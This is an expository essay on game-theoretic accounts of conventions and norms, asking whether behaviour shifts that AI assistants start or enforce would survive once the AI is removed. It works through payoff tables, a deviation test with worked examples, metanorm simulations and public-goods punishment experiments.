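# Self-enforcing conventions and sanction-dependent norms in values shaped by AI

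## Conventions, norms and the ways AI enters them

People follow shared patterns in much of what they do, such as driving on one side of the road, opening letters with a set phrase, tipping waiters and splitting bills. Philosophers and economists sort these patterns by what sustains them. Some last because each person does better by matching the rest. Others require some sacrifice from each person and last only while somebody rewards compliance or punishes violations. AI systems now affect both kinds through the words they suggest, the settings they preselect and the requests they refuse. When an AI changes a pattern, whether the change would last without the AI depends a good deal on which kind of pattern it is.

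Driving on the right is the standard example of a self-enforcing convention. Italians keep right to avoid crashing, and if all the other drivers moved to the left, each of them would move too, whatever the traffic code said. Guala (2013) observes in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* that hardly any Italian keeps right for fear of the police.

A common pot of money works differently. Suppose four housemates can each put in €10, and whatever the pot buys is worth twice its cost, with the value shared equally. If all four pay, each gets €20 of value. If one keeps her €10 while the others pay, she ends up with €25 (her own ten plus a quarter of sixty) and the other three get €15 each. If nobody pays, everyone keeps their €10. All four would rather everyone paid than nobody did, but each would most like to keep her own €10 while the other three pay.

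### Who gains by deviating alone

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the contrast exact. In the tables below the first number in each cell goes to the person choosing the row and the second to the person choosing the column. The numbers are Guala's, with lanes and payments in place of his own labels. The driving case is a coordination game:

| | Other driver keeps right | Other driver keeps left |
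|---|---|---|
| Keeps right | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Keeps left | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

When both drivers keep right, a driver who moves to the left alone reduces both drivers' payoffs from 10 to 0, so neither gains by deviating. The same is true when both keep left. There are therefore two stable patterns, and the payoffs don't favour either.

With only two people, the pot is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, no matter what the other does.

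| | Other pays in | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Holds back | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, if both people are paying, one who stops goes from 2 to 3. Holding back earns one point more whatever the other person does (3 instead of 2 if the other pays, 1 instead of 0 if not). Both people can work this out, and if both hold back, they get 1 each when they could have had 2.

Game theorists call a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium when no one could do better by changing only their own choice. A pattern is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium even when no one rewards or punishes anyone. By that standard, general payment into the pot is not self-enforcing, but general non-payment is, because a lone payer would fall from 1 to 0. A self-enforcing pattern can therefore leave everyone worse off than another pattern would.

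Mutual non-payment differs from driving on the right because it is not what the philosopher David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, calls a "coordination equilibrium". In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would be better off if any one person, himself or someone else, had chosen differently. Drivers on the right are in one, since each wants the others to keep right as well, but when two people both withhold payment, each wishes the other had paid.

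### Lewis, Ullmann-Margalit and Bicchieri

Lewis wanted to show how language could rest on convention even though people never met to agree on what words would mean. He argued that a convention needs a recurring situation in which people want to match one another and a record of their having done so, but no agreement. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, which gives each of them a reason to conform, and each new act of conforming adds to the record.

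The definition that later writers mostly discuss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if five things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
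4. Each person wants all to conform, provided that all the others do, or all but one.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that each person would want all to follow on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions, since keeping left would have worked just as well. The first clause is stricter than Lewis needed, and his final version allows occasional exceptions.

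Critics have challenged nearly every part of Lewis's account, and they still dispute whether a convention also implies that people ought to follow it. One objection, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, matters for AI. He imagined an isolated people who believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language, and he argued that their language is still conventional even though they know of no alternative. People who have adopted a phrase or a setting from software may likewise be unaware that they had a choice. The objection doesn't undermine Lewis's core idea that a convention is a regularity people follow because others follow it and each does better by matching them.

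Some of Lewis's examples show that a pattern can start for one reason and continue for another. Four campers looking for firewood keep covering the same ground, so they agree that each will search in a different compass direction. At first each man may go his way because he promised to. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced one of them. The newcomer takes his predecessor's direction because that way he has the ground to himself. The pattern now continues because it benefits all four, and the benefit would be the same if an AI's suggestion had started it.

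A convention can also end because the coordination problem it solved disappears, without any change in enforcement. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would call back. The rule lasted about a decade, until the exchange stopped cutting calls off.

Police stop people for driving on the wrong side of the road, but Lewis argued that drivers would follow the convention anyway. If he expected everyone else to be on the left, he would be there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". A fine matters little compared with a head-on collision, so a punishment that agrees with the convention is superfluous, and drivers will ignore one that goes against it. He made a similar point about legal tender law, under which a creditor who refuses official currency can no longer enforce the debt.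 Tradesmen would accept the currency without that law, because other tradesmen accept it. The argument relies on preferences that Lewis reports having and attributes to nearly everyone else, and it would fail for a penalty worse than a crash. But it is persuasive for ordinary fines, so the fact that somebody punishes breaches of a pattern is poor evidence that the pattern depends on the punishment.

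Ullmann-Margalit (1977), in *The Emergence of Norms*, argued that certain types of norm solve problems created by the structure of a situation, and she classified them by the problem each solves. Coordination norms settle which of several acceptable patterns people will follow. Prisoner's-dilemma norms have to keep people at an outcome that each would individually do better to leave. Norms of partiality, the third type, belong to situations of inequality. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, illustrated the three types with norms of driving, honour and private property, but was not entirely sure what the book's main thesis was. Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, found the treatment of coordination and prisoner's-dilemma norms still convincing nearly forty years later, but thought that norms of partiality needed much more work.

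A norm in a prisoner's dilemma adds a sanction, which is a reward or penalty for following or breaking a rule, including approval, blame and exclusion. Guala shows the effect in the payoff table. If the payoff for holding back against a payer falls from 3 to 0 and the others stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which both paying (2, 2) and both holding back (1, 1) are stable. A reproach or the loss of future business could lower the payoff this way. Any penalty above 1 is enough, because holding back alone is then worth less than the 2 each player gets when both pay. If the penalty is removed, the payoff returns to 3 and players again have a reason to stop paying. Such a rule is a sanction-dependent norm, meaning that people give something up to follow it and it holds only while someone punishes breaches or rewards compliance.

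Guilt can lower the same payoff, as Guala notes, and it does so without outside enforcement. This is one reason to be careful about inferring from a game's structure alone that a norm depends on sanctions. The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study by Reuben and Riedl (2013), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes in its revised text, all the groups contributing to a common good drifted towards free-riding when members could not punish one another, while many groups maintained their contributions when members could. Yet the same entry notes that people often follow norms in complete anonymity, when the chance of being caught is close to zero.

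Bicchieri's (2006) account in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, accommodates both findings. By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and think they ought to (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that those others may punish or reward them. Because the preference is conditional, someone who stops believing that others comply goes back to playing the original game and withholds cooperation.

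Bicchieri lists three reasons for complying with a norm: fear of punishment, the wish to please, and the view that what others expect is reasonable. Only the third still applies when people are anonymous, and she argues that a norm will last in a large group of strangers only if that reason moves enough of them. Her "social norm" is therefore a wider category than a sanction-dependent norm, since some social norms would continue for a time without enforcement because of what people believe about each other. This makes the effects of an AI harder to judge. Two offices might follow the same costly rule under the same software, but once the software was removed, the rule might collapse in one and persist in the other because people there had come to think it fair and to trust that their colleagues did too.

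### What can hold a pattern up

Coordination and punishment are two supports among several. With an AI in the picture there are six to tell apart.

| Support | Why the pattern continues | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Matching the others pays | Drivers keep right |
| Sanctions by people | Others would blame, shun or fine a breach | A housemate pays into the pot to avoid a row |
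| Sanctions by an AI | Software praises compliance, or makes a breach slower or less pleasant | An employee softens a message because the writing assistant flags the blunt version |
| Habit | Carrying on takes no thought | Someone signs off with a phrase picked up years ago |
| Conviction | The person thinks it right, whatever others do | A vegetarian turns down meat at a table of meat-eaters |
| Production by the AI | The software does it, and people let it through | All of a team's meeting notes have the same layout because an assistant writes them |

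Bicchieri separates habit and conviction from social norms by asking whether a person would carry on if others stopped. She would go on brushing her teeth if most people gave it up, and even in a place without laws she would still recoil from killing people she dislikes. Neither choice depends on what others do. A value that a person acts on from conviction in this way is internalised, and an AI that helped to instil it could vanish without affecting it. Bicchieri adds the case of winter coats in Pittsburgh, which everyone wears and expects others to wear. Wearing them is not a convention, because each person does it to keep warm. Some changes that AI brings about will be similar. A person who learns a quicker way to do her accounts from a chatbot will keep using it for her own benefit, whatever others do.

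An AI can sanction people without the loss of time and goodwill that a human punisher suffers. That loss makes every onlooker prefer that somebody else do the punishing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a second-order public goods problem. It adds that sanctions tend to work well in small groups, where members know one another and can keep watch. A writing assistant that flags every rude sentence spares colleagues the burden of enforcement, and it works as well in a company of fifty thousand as in an office of five. It could in principle sustain a burdensome rule that the people under it would never have taken the trouble to enforce. Those people might then be slow to take over if the flags stopped appearing.

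Of the supports for a shared practice, production by the AI is the easiest to overlook, because it looks like conformity. If nine in ten of a firm's emails open with the same courteous line, an observer cannot tell from the count alone whether the staff prefer the line, feel obliged to use it, or have never noticed it. If the assistant simply writes it, no person is following a rule. The line would disappear if the assistant were switched off, without anybody changing their mind, unless readers had come to expect it and would take its absence for coldness. In that case, interdependence or the fear of a colleague's displeasure has begun to help sustain the line.

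Real patterns of behavior usually have more than one of these supports. Drivers, for example, follow the rules of the road to avoid both collisions and fines. How durable a pattern is depends on which of its supports would be enough to sustain it alone.

### How AI enters

An AI-induced shift is a change in what people do, say or approve of that would not have happened without the AI's influence. The influence can come through several channels, all of them ordinary.

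A default is the option that applies when nobody chooses. A meeting assistant transcribes every call unless someone switches it off, and after a few months colleagues who miss a meeting assume there will be a transcript. Wording is the text the system supplies. For example, an email program offers to finish a sentence with "thanks for reaching out", and the writer accepts. A recommendation is an option the system names when a person asks, as when the organiser of a running club asks a chatbot which messaging app the members should use.

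A chatbot's approval and refusal come closer to the sanctions people use on each other. When a teenager pastes in a draft apology, the chatbot may praise her for owning up to her mistake. It may also refuse a restaurant owner who asks for ten glowing reviews from invented customers.

When people want to match each other's choices, a small influence can be enough to determine which option they settle on. In Guala's laboratory game, groups of three earned tokens if all of them picked the same one of two buttons, red on the left of the screen and blue on the right. Of 141 participants, 93 chose red in the first round, and red was twice as likely as blue to become the group's fixed choice. Guala attributes red's lead to people looking at the left side of a screen first. Once a group had matched, it nearly always kept matching. The colour itself didn't matter to participants, and people with real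 preferences between two options would be harder to influence, but many of the choices that software now presents matter about as little to its users.

The channel through which AI causes a shift does not determine what sustains it afterwards. In the running club, the chatbot named an app once, the members joined, and each now stays because the others are there. This is a seeded convention, one that an AI started or tipped into place, and it no longer depends on the AI. The restaurant reviews have the same structure as the common pot. Each owner gains from a few fake reviews, but all of them lose when customers stop believing any reviews. If owners hold off only because the software will not write fakes, each will stand to gain from faking once the software allows it. If they hold off because they think faking is wrong, or because a rival would expose them, their restraint does not depend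 on the software's refusal.

We can test each shift by asking whether it would last if AI assistants stopped praising and refusing but went on drafting, suggesting and filling in settings as before. The club would stay on its app. The reviews, the softened messages and the teenager's candour might or might not last.

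## How to test whether a shift needs enforcement

An AI assistant that writes up a design agency's jobs calls the version a client has to approve the "proof". The staff used to say "master", but after a year most of them say "proof" too. A translation program urges freelance translators to tell clients which passages a machine translated. Most of them now do, although some clients then ask for a discount. We can judge whether either habit would outlast the software by checking whether one person would gain by dropping it while everyone else kept it and the AI no longer contributed anything. This deviation test applies the idea of a Nash equilibrium to the situation after the AI is gone.

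### Running the test

The first step is to name the behaviour and its alternative, because the answer can depend on the alternative. A translator who stops disclosing could say nothing, or she could claim to have done all the work by hand. Lying carries risks that silence doesn't, so translators might keep disclosing if the only alternative were lying, but stop if they could say nothing. The behaviour also has to be something people do, so a disclosure line that the program adds to invoices automatically doesn't count.

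The next step is to list what one person would gain and lose by switching alone. The losses are easy to undercount. *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen, 1999) divides the penalties for breaking a norm into six kinds, which make a useful checklist. The "automatic" sanction is the loss from failing to match other people, so it belongs with coordination and not with the sanctions people impose on each other.

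| Penalty | Example | What it costs other people to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | A driver on the wrong side of the road crashes | Nothing, since nobody has to step in |
| Guilt | A thief feels bad although nobody will catch him | Nothing at the time, though parents and schools put effort into instilling it |
| Shame | A professor's colleagues learn of his arrest | Nothing, since he feels it even if they keep quiet |
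| Informational | An applicant in casual clothes seems not to care about the job | Less than nothing, since the employer avoids a bad hire |
| Bilateral costly | A husband divorces an unfaithful wife | One person bears the cost |
| Multilateral costly | Neighbours stop inviting a divorced man to dinner | Many people bear some of the cost |

Each kind has a matching reward, such as gratitude or a good reputation. The last column matters once the AI has gone. Clients who avoid a translator because her silence makes her look unreliable are protecting themselves, so they will continue without encouragement, but colleagues who have to confront her need some reason to take the trouble.

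Some losses arrive late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* retells the economist Robert Sugden's example of two academics who swap houses every summer. One who leaves the other's house in a mess avoids an afternoon's cleaning this year, but may not get a clean house back next year. A list that stopped at the end of the first summer would miss that loss and give the wrong answer.

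The next step is to remove from the list whatever the AI contributes, including praise, warnings, delays, refusals and any work it saves those who comply. For example, if the AI drafts the disclosure statement, a translator without it has to write her own. People's beliefs stay on the list, even those they learned from the AI, because they won't forget them when it is switched off.

The last step is to check the sign of what remains. If following the pattern is still better for a person than switching, she has no reason to switch, but if it is worse, she does. At exactly zero, she has no reason to switch or to stay, and the habit can fade by accident.

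### A formula for the net gain

The list can be written as a sum. Let p be the share of people who follow the pattern, and let D(p) be the net gain to one person from following it, compared with switching:

D(p) = v + k(2p − 1) + hp + m − c

- v is conviction, including any guilt the person would feel about switching.
- k is the stake in matching others.
- h is the strength of sanctions by people.
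- m is what the AI adds, through rewards, obstacles or saved effort.
- c is the cost of complying.

This model is illustrative, and all the numbers in the cases below are invented. The units measure whatever the person cares about, including money and embarrassment.

Someone who says "proof" will match a randomly chosen colleague with probability p, and someone who says "master" will match with probability 1 − p. If each match is worth k, the matching term is kp − k(1 − p) = k(2p − 1), which is zero when the staff are evenly split and negative when most of them say "master".

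Sanctions by people enter as hp on the assumption that only those who follow a rule punish breaches of it. A translator surrounded by others who keep quiet would therefore not be punished by any of them for keeping quiet too.

Conviction can keep people to a norm when no one is watching, but only if it is strong enough. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of a daughter who could steal 30 from an employer without anyone finding out. She will steal unless her guilt would outweigh the 30, and an employer who can tell that it wouldn't won't hire her. If her guilt would be strong enough, she stays honest and gets the job, and she never has to feel it. The philosopher Frank Hindriks has also developed a theory of how social norms can motivate people without sanctions, and motives of this kind belong in v.

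### Three cases

In each case 80% of people follow the pattern, so p = 0.8.

**The shared term.** Nobody at the agency thinks "proof" or "master" is the morally better word (v = 0), and nobody scolds a colleague for using the wrong one (h = 0). But a mix-up can send the wrong file to a client, so k = 3. The assistant's suggestions add 1 and the effort of remembering the newer word subtracts 0.2, so the net gain from saying "proof" is 3 × 0.6 + 1 − 0.2 = 2.6. Without the assistant it is 1.6, so a person who went back to "master" alone would still be worse off.

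**The disclosure norm with weak human sanctions.** The translators value candour a little (v = 0.3) and gain nothing from matching each other (k = 0). Their colleagues mildly disapprove of silence (h = 1). The program thanks those who disclose and keeps prompting those who don't, which is worth 1.5. Discounts cost 2. With the program running, D is 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.6. Without it, D is −0.9, and each translator does better by not disclosing.

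**The disclosure norm with strong human sanctions.** Everything is the same except that colleagues mind a great deal, so h = 2.5. D is 1.8 with the program and 0.3 without it, so even without the program, disclosing is still slightly better than not disclosing.

| | D with the AI | D without the AI | Tipping share without the AI | D with no sanctions from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared term | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
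| Disclosure, weak human sanctions | 0.6 | −0.9 | None | −1.7 |
| Disclosure, strong human sanctions | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | −1.7 |

In the last column, both h and m are zero. This separates whether a shift needs the AI from whether it needs enforcement by anybody. The shared term needs neither the AI nor enforcement. Disclosure needs enforcement in both versions, but colleagues can supply it themselves if they mind enough.

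The test's result without the AI doesn't depend on m, the strength of the program's influence on translators. An investigator who can't measure m can still run the test if she has some idea of the discounts translators face, what their colleagues think of silence and how many translators disclose. The size of m matters for explaining how the shift began.

### The tipping share

The tipping share is the share of people following a pattern above which following it pays and below which it doesn't. Setting D(p) to zero and solving for p gives

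p* = (k + c − v − m) / (2k + h)

For the shared term without the assistant, this share is 3.2 / 6, or about 0.53. Above it, more people have reason to say "proof", which raises the share and strengthens the reason. Below it, the same process favours "master".

With the assistant running, the tipping share falls to 37%. If 45% of the staff say "proof", the word will therefore spread while the assistant is in use, but die out if the agency cancels its subscription at that point. Cancelling at 80% makes no difference, because the word spreads without the assistant once 53% of the staff use it.

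When nobody says "proof", though, D is −2.2 even with the assistant's help, because the first person to use the word would match no one. That person would adopt it only if the assistant's contribution exceeded 3.2. Otherwise the word has to start some other way, such as a team adopting it together.

The disclosure norm with weak human sanctions has no tipping share once the program is gone, because the formula gives 1.7 and a share can't exceed 1. Even if every other translator disclosed, one who kept quiet would be better off by 0.7. Each translator who stops disclosing also leaves one fewer person who might disapprove, so the loss from disclosing grows from 0.9 to 1.7 as the norm disappears.

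With strong human sanctions the tipping share is 0.68, so the norm survives if the program shuts down when 80% of translators disclose, but collapses if it shuts down at 60%, where D is −0.2. The translators' values, their colleagues' disapproval and their clients' discounts are the same in both cases.

The formula describes a typical person, but real people differ. After the weak norm collapsed, a translator whose conviction was worth more than 2 would still disclose, because her conviction alone would outweigh the discount. An AI-induced shift can therefore shrink to a committed minority without disappearing.

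The other simplification is that human sanctions grow steadily with p. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often punish free-riders together, and do so when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If translators speak up only when they expect support, sanctions could stay close to zero until p reaches some level and then jump. A norm that looked safe under the straight-line assumption might then be much closer to collapse.

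### Punishers are players too

A serious objection is that the formula treats human sanctions as part of the surroundings, although the people who blame and exclude others are making choices too. Once they count as players, a norm that depends on punishment can also be a Nash equilibrium. Translators disclose because colleagues would otherwise shun them, the colleagues have their own reasons to shun offenders, and nobody gains by changing course alone. On this view, the disclosure norm is as self-enforcing as driving on the right.

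The objection applies to nearly any rule. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, by the cultural evolution theorists Boyd and Richerson (1992), makes this point in its title, and the formula shows why. Suppose translators punished anyone who failed to deliver work in purple type, which nobody wanted and which lowered each translator's payoff by 2. With h = 2.5 and everyone else complying, a translator would still be 0.5 better off using purple. The calculation doesn't include the rule's benefit to the group.

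Sometimes people enforce an arrangement just by being ready to stop cooperating, without any separate punishment. Sugden argued that the academics who swap houses could settle into "tit-for-tat", in which each looks after the other's house as long as the other does the same.

Sociologists and anthropologists have long treated an institution as a body of rules, while economists tend to treat it as an equilibrium, according to a review of *Understanding Institutions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, argue that neither account is adequate alone and that institutions are "rules-in-equilibrium". Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, replied that the equilibrium theory is fundamental and that the ordinary Nash equilibrium suits it best. They disagree about how important the rules are, but on both views a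 norm with dependable punishers can qualify as an equilibrium.

The objection is right that whether a pattern enforces itself depends on who counts as part of it, and a disclosure norm together with its human enforcers may be stable. But if the translation program also counts as a player, the weakly sanctioned version is stable too, which doesn't help anyone predict what will happen when the program shuts down. The useful test is whether the equilibrium survives when the AI is removed as a player.

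The test is to list what each party does, including those who punish, then remove the AI and check whether each remaining person still does best by carrying on. The translators pass under strong sanctions but fail under weak ones, where each would gain 0.9 by keeping quiet.

A practical reason to delete the AI and leave the human punishers in place is that a company can retire a program, or change what it praises, in an afternoon, but can't do the same to a few thousand translators. Human enforcement can also fail, but for reasons that have to be found among the enforcers.

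### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

That requires a second deviation test, where the choice is between confronting a colleague who kept quiet and letting it pass. The strong version of the disclosure norm survives only if enough translators keep choosing to confront such colleagues.

People may not punish non-cooperators because of the second-order public goods problem, in which cooperators who never punish can take advantage of those who do (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). However, *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) reports that laboratory and field data suggest people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will never be repeated. The paper presents this as a puzzle, because existing models implied that such altruism would be stable only in small groups.

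One proposed solution is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested the idea in a computer model in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and ran it for much longer.

Twenty simulated agents get repeated chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. An agent cheats if its "boldness" exceeds the chance that any given onlooker will see. Its "vengefulness" is the probability that it punishes cheating it has seen. Each punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the cheat. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave extra copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with a few random mutations.

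In this version the norm against cheating nearly always collapsed. Agents who left the punishing to others did better, so vengefulness died out and boldness then rose. Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who had seen cheating and not punished it. This again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. The norm took hold in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place at 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed over the long run.

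They argue that enforcement weakened because it had succeeded. Timid agents cheat only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent who sees such cheating is equally unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so it scores better by ignoring the cheating than by punishing it. Lenient agents then multiply, punishment weakens and bolder cheating returns. When no one cheats for a long time, vengefulness can also drift up or down at random because it doesn't affect anyone's score.

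The size of the penalties explains why the norm held for as long as it did. Eighteen onlookers could each take 9 from the payoff of an agent who lets a cheat pass. If all of them always punish, then by a rough count the agent loses less by punishing the cheat as long as each onlooker has more than about a 1.2% chance of noticing its leniency. Galan and Izquierdo thought such heavy punishment of leniency unrealistic, since people grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who didn't complain about it. When they cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's own loss from imposing it to a tenth, which raises the threshold to about 12%, the norm collapsed quickly.

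More surprisingly, raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run. The greater temptation led agents to cheat more in view of others, so agents who failed to punish were caught more often and vengefulness stayed high.

Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's original results. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last unless the same agents punished both cheating and leniency, but this replication found no support for that requirement. How long metanorms can sustain a norm therefore seems to depend on modelling choices that nobody has settled.

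For norms that an AI enforces, the drift is the most worrying part of Galan and Izquierdo's explanation. If a program's prompts prevent almost every breach, translators rarely need to object to one, and their willingness to object could weaken unnoticed. The value of h measured while the program is running might then be too high. This is an inference from simulated agents, and experiments that remove sanctions from real people are a better guide to what happens once sanctions end.

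### When the AI supplies the signal

Some patterns fail when the AI is removed even though nobody was enforcing them. Suppose two friends eat out together every week. One prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's, but both would rather eat together than alone. A shared meal is worth 2 to the friend whose favourite restaurant they go to and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth 0. If they let one coin toss decide, each gets 1.5 on average. If each chooses at random separately, with odds that give neither a reason to change them, they often end up at different restaurants and each averages two-thirds.

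Game theorists call the coin-toss arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Traffic lights work the same way, by giving drivers a common signal about whose turn it is. Guala and Hindriks show in *A Unified Social Ontology* (2014) that each player in such an equilibrium follows a rule of the form "if X then do Y".

An AI can supply the X. If a chatbot picks the restaurant where two friends meet each week, neither gains by ignoring its choice, because the other will follow it. The chatbot doesn't praise or blame either friend, so m is zero. Removing the chatbot would still leave their rule referring to nothing, but they could replace it with a coin flip and wouldn't need an enforcer.

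A practice may collapse merely because people have lost a signal, so a test needs to rule this out before concluding that the practice needs enforcement. For example, an office that stops rotating its on-call duty when the scheduling assistant disappears may resume immediately once somebody pins up a calendar.

### Self-enforcing does not mean permanent

A pattern can pass every version of the test and still end. People sometimes deviate without gaining by it, because they forget, misread a message or try something new. If enough people deviate at once, the share following the pattern drops below the tipping share, and everyone else then has reason to deviate too.

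The economist Peyton Young worked out what such accidents do over long periods. In his model, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises it, play without mistakes can settle into a convention in which everyone has done the same thing for as long as anybody can remember. Young added random mistakes, which can eventually dislodge any convention. As mistakes become very rare, the group spends almost all its time in only some conventions, which he called stochastically stable. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise found that continual random mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that matter in the long run.

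Suppose twenty staff at the agency each choose between the two words every week. Each picks whichever word would have worked better given last week's shares, but has a 5% chance of using the other by mistake. Because the assistant has gone, the tipping share for "proof" is 0.53.

If everyone intends to say "proof", ten of them have to slip in the same week for the staff to switch to "master", which happens about once in 88 million weeks. If everyone intends to say "master", it takes eleven slips in the same week to switch them back, and the average wait is about 1.9 billion weeks. Over an immense span of time, the staff would therefore favour "master" about 95% of the time. Both words are self-enforcing, and they differ only in the 0.2 burden of remembering the newer one.

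With the assistant running, chance favours "proof" in the long run, because thirteen people would have to slip to displace it and only eight to establish it. Removing the assistant makes chance favour the other word, even though nobody has any reason to stop saying "proof" the next day.

For a group of twenty, waits this long have no practical meaning. But in a team of five, three mistakes are enough to switch the team from either word to the other, and the average wait is about 860 weeks, or about 16.5 years. A higher rate of mistakes would shorten it.

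These calculations assume that people slip independently, but often they don't. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that Young's approach can give unrealistic results when players can act as a group. The deviation test has the same limitation because it considers only one person leaving alone. If ten of the twenty staff agreed to go back to "master", the share saying "proof" would fall to half, and the other ten would have reason to join them, which would leave everyone 0.2 better off.

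## What happens in experiments when enforcement or guidance stops

The deviation test makes two predictions that experimenters can check without any AI. If only punishment makes cooperation worthwhile, people should cooperate less when punishment stops. If a bonus has helped a group settle on matching choices, the group should keep them when the bonus shrinks, as long as matching still pays. Economists have tested both predictions with real money, and the main results agree with them. But several related studies found that enforcement can change people in ways that outlast it, and not always for the better.

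### Taking punishment away

In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), 112 students in Zurich played a version of the common pot in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could put any number into a project and keep the rest. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so holding back always earned a student the most, as it did for the housemates.

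If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. A student who keeps her 20 while the others contribute everything earns 44.

In half the rounds, the students then saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each penalty point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Three points would make free-riding pay less than contributing, because they would cut 44 tokens to 30.8. The students often imposed more than that. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, enough to cut 44 tokens to about 14.

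Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played the punishment rounds first, and others played them second. Some kept the same three partners, while others joined a new random group every round. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20, in the last round with punishment and the last round without it, calculated from the session and group averages in the paper.

| | Last round with punishment | Last round without punishment |
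|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, punishment first | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| New groups each round, punishment second | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Same group throughout, punishment first | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| Same group throughout, punishment second | 18.3 | 3.0 |

When students in the changing groups lost the power to punish, their contributions dropped in the next round. By the eighth round without punishment, they were giving slightly less than 2 tokens. When students played first without punishment, contributions fell to about 2 tokens, jumped as soon as punishment became possible, and kept rising to 13.

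Comparing the two orders gives no sign that ten rounds of enforcement made cooperation a habit. By the end of the rounds without punishment, students who had already played under it were giving about as little as students who had never experienced it. Averaged over all ten of those rounds, they gave slightly less, at 3.4 tokens against 4.5 in the changing groups and 7.4 against 7.6 in the fixed ones. The comparison is rough, since it rests on three sessions and ten groups. The students who played without punishment second had also had more practice, which may have taught them to free-ride and hidden a small benefit from the earlier enforcement.

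Contributions fell once punishment ended, as the deviation test predicts, but more slowly. A person who cared only about her own earnings would have stopped contributing in the first unpunished round, but the averages took eight rounds to reach their lowest point. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute this kind of decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone gave four-fifths of the previous round's average, an average of 12 tokens would shrink to about 2 in eight rounds without any change in people's values. A norm that goes against people's self-interest can therefore appear to be holding up fairly well for some time after enforcement ends.

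The experiment also shows that an investigator could get the test wrong by assuming that people are selfish. Punishing cost money, and students in the changing groups had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again, so selfish players would never have punished anyone. The investigator would therefore have set h, the strength of human sanctions in the formula, to zero and predicted that the opportunity to punish made no difference. In fact, the changing groups gave about three times as much when they could punish.

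### Taking a bonus away

The closest counterpart for coordination is an experiment with a "weak-link" game, in which a group's result depends on whoever makes the least effort. In *A change would do you good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) presented the game as work in a company. At first, players gained little from coordinating, and groups typically got stuck at a poor outcome. Groups did better when the experimenters raised the reward for coordinating. Brandts and Cooper report that cutting the reward after groups had settled on a higher level of effort had "little effect on behavior".

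An invented example shows why a temporary bonus can have lasting results. Four colleagues each decide whether to spend ten hours on a joint bid or none. Each hour costs a person €10 in free time, and the bid pays each of them €12 for every hour worked by whoever worked least. If all four work ten hours, each gains €20, and anyone who stopped would lose that gain. If none of them works, a person who started alone would lose €100. Both patterns are self-enforcing, so the four can get stuck in the worse one.

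A colleague will start only if she is at least 83% sure that the other three will work too, because she would be giving up €100 worth of time for a chance at €120. If the rate rises to €20 an hour, she only needs to be 50% sure. Suppose the higher rate persuades all four to start, and later falls back to €12. She needs to be 83% sure again, but she now has little reason to doubt the others because she has seen them put in their hours on every bid. The higher bonus was needed only to create this confidence, which lasts after the bonus falls.

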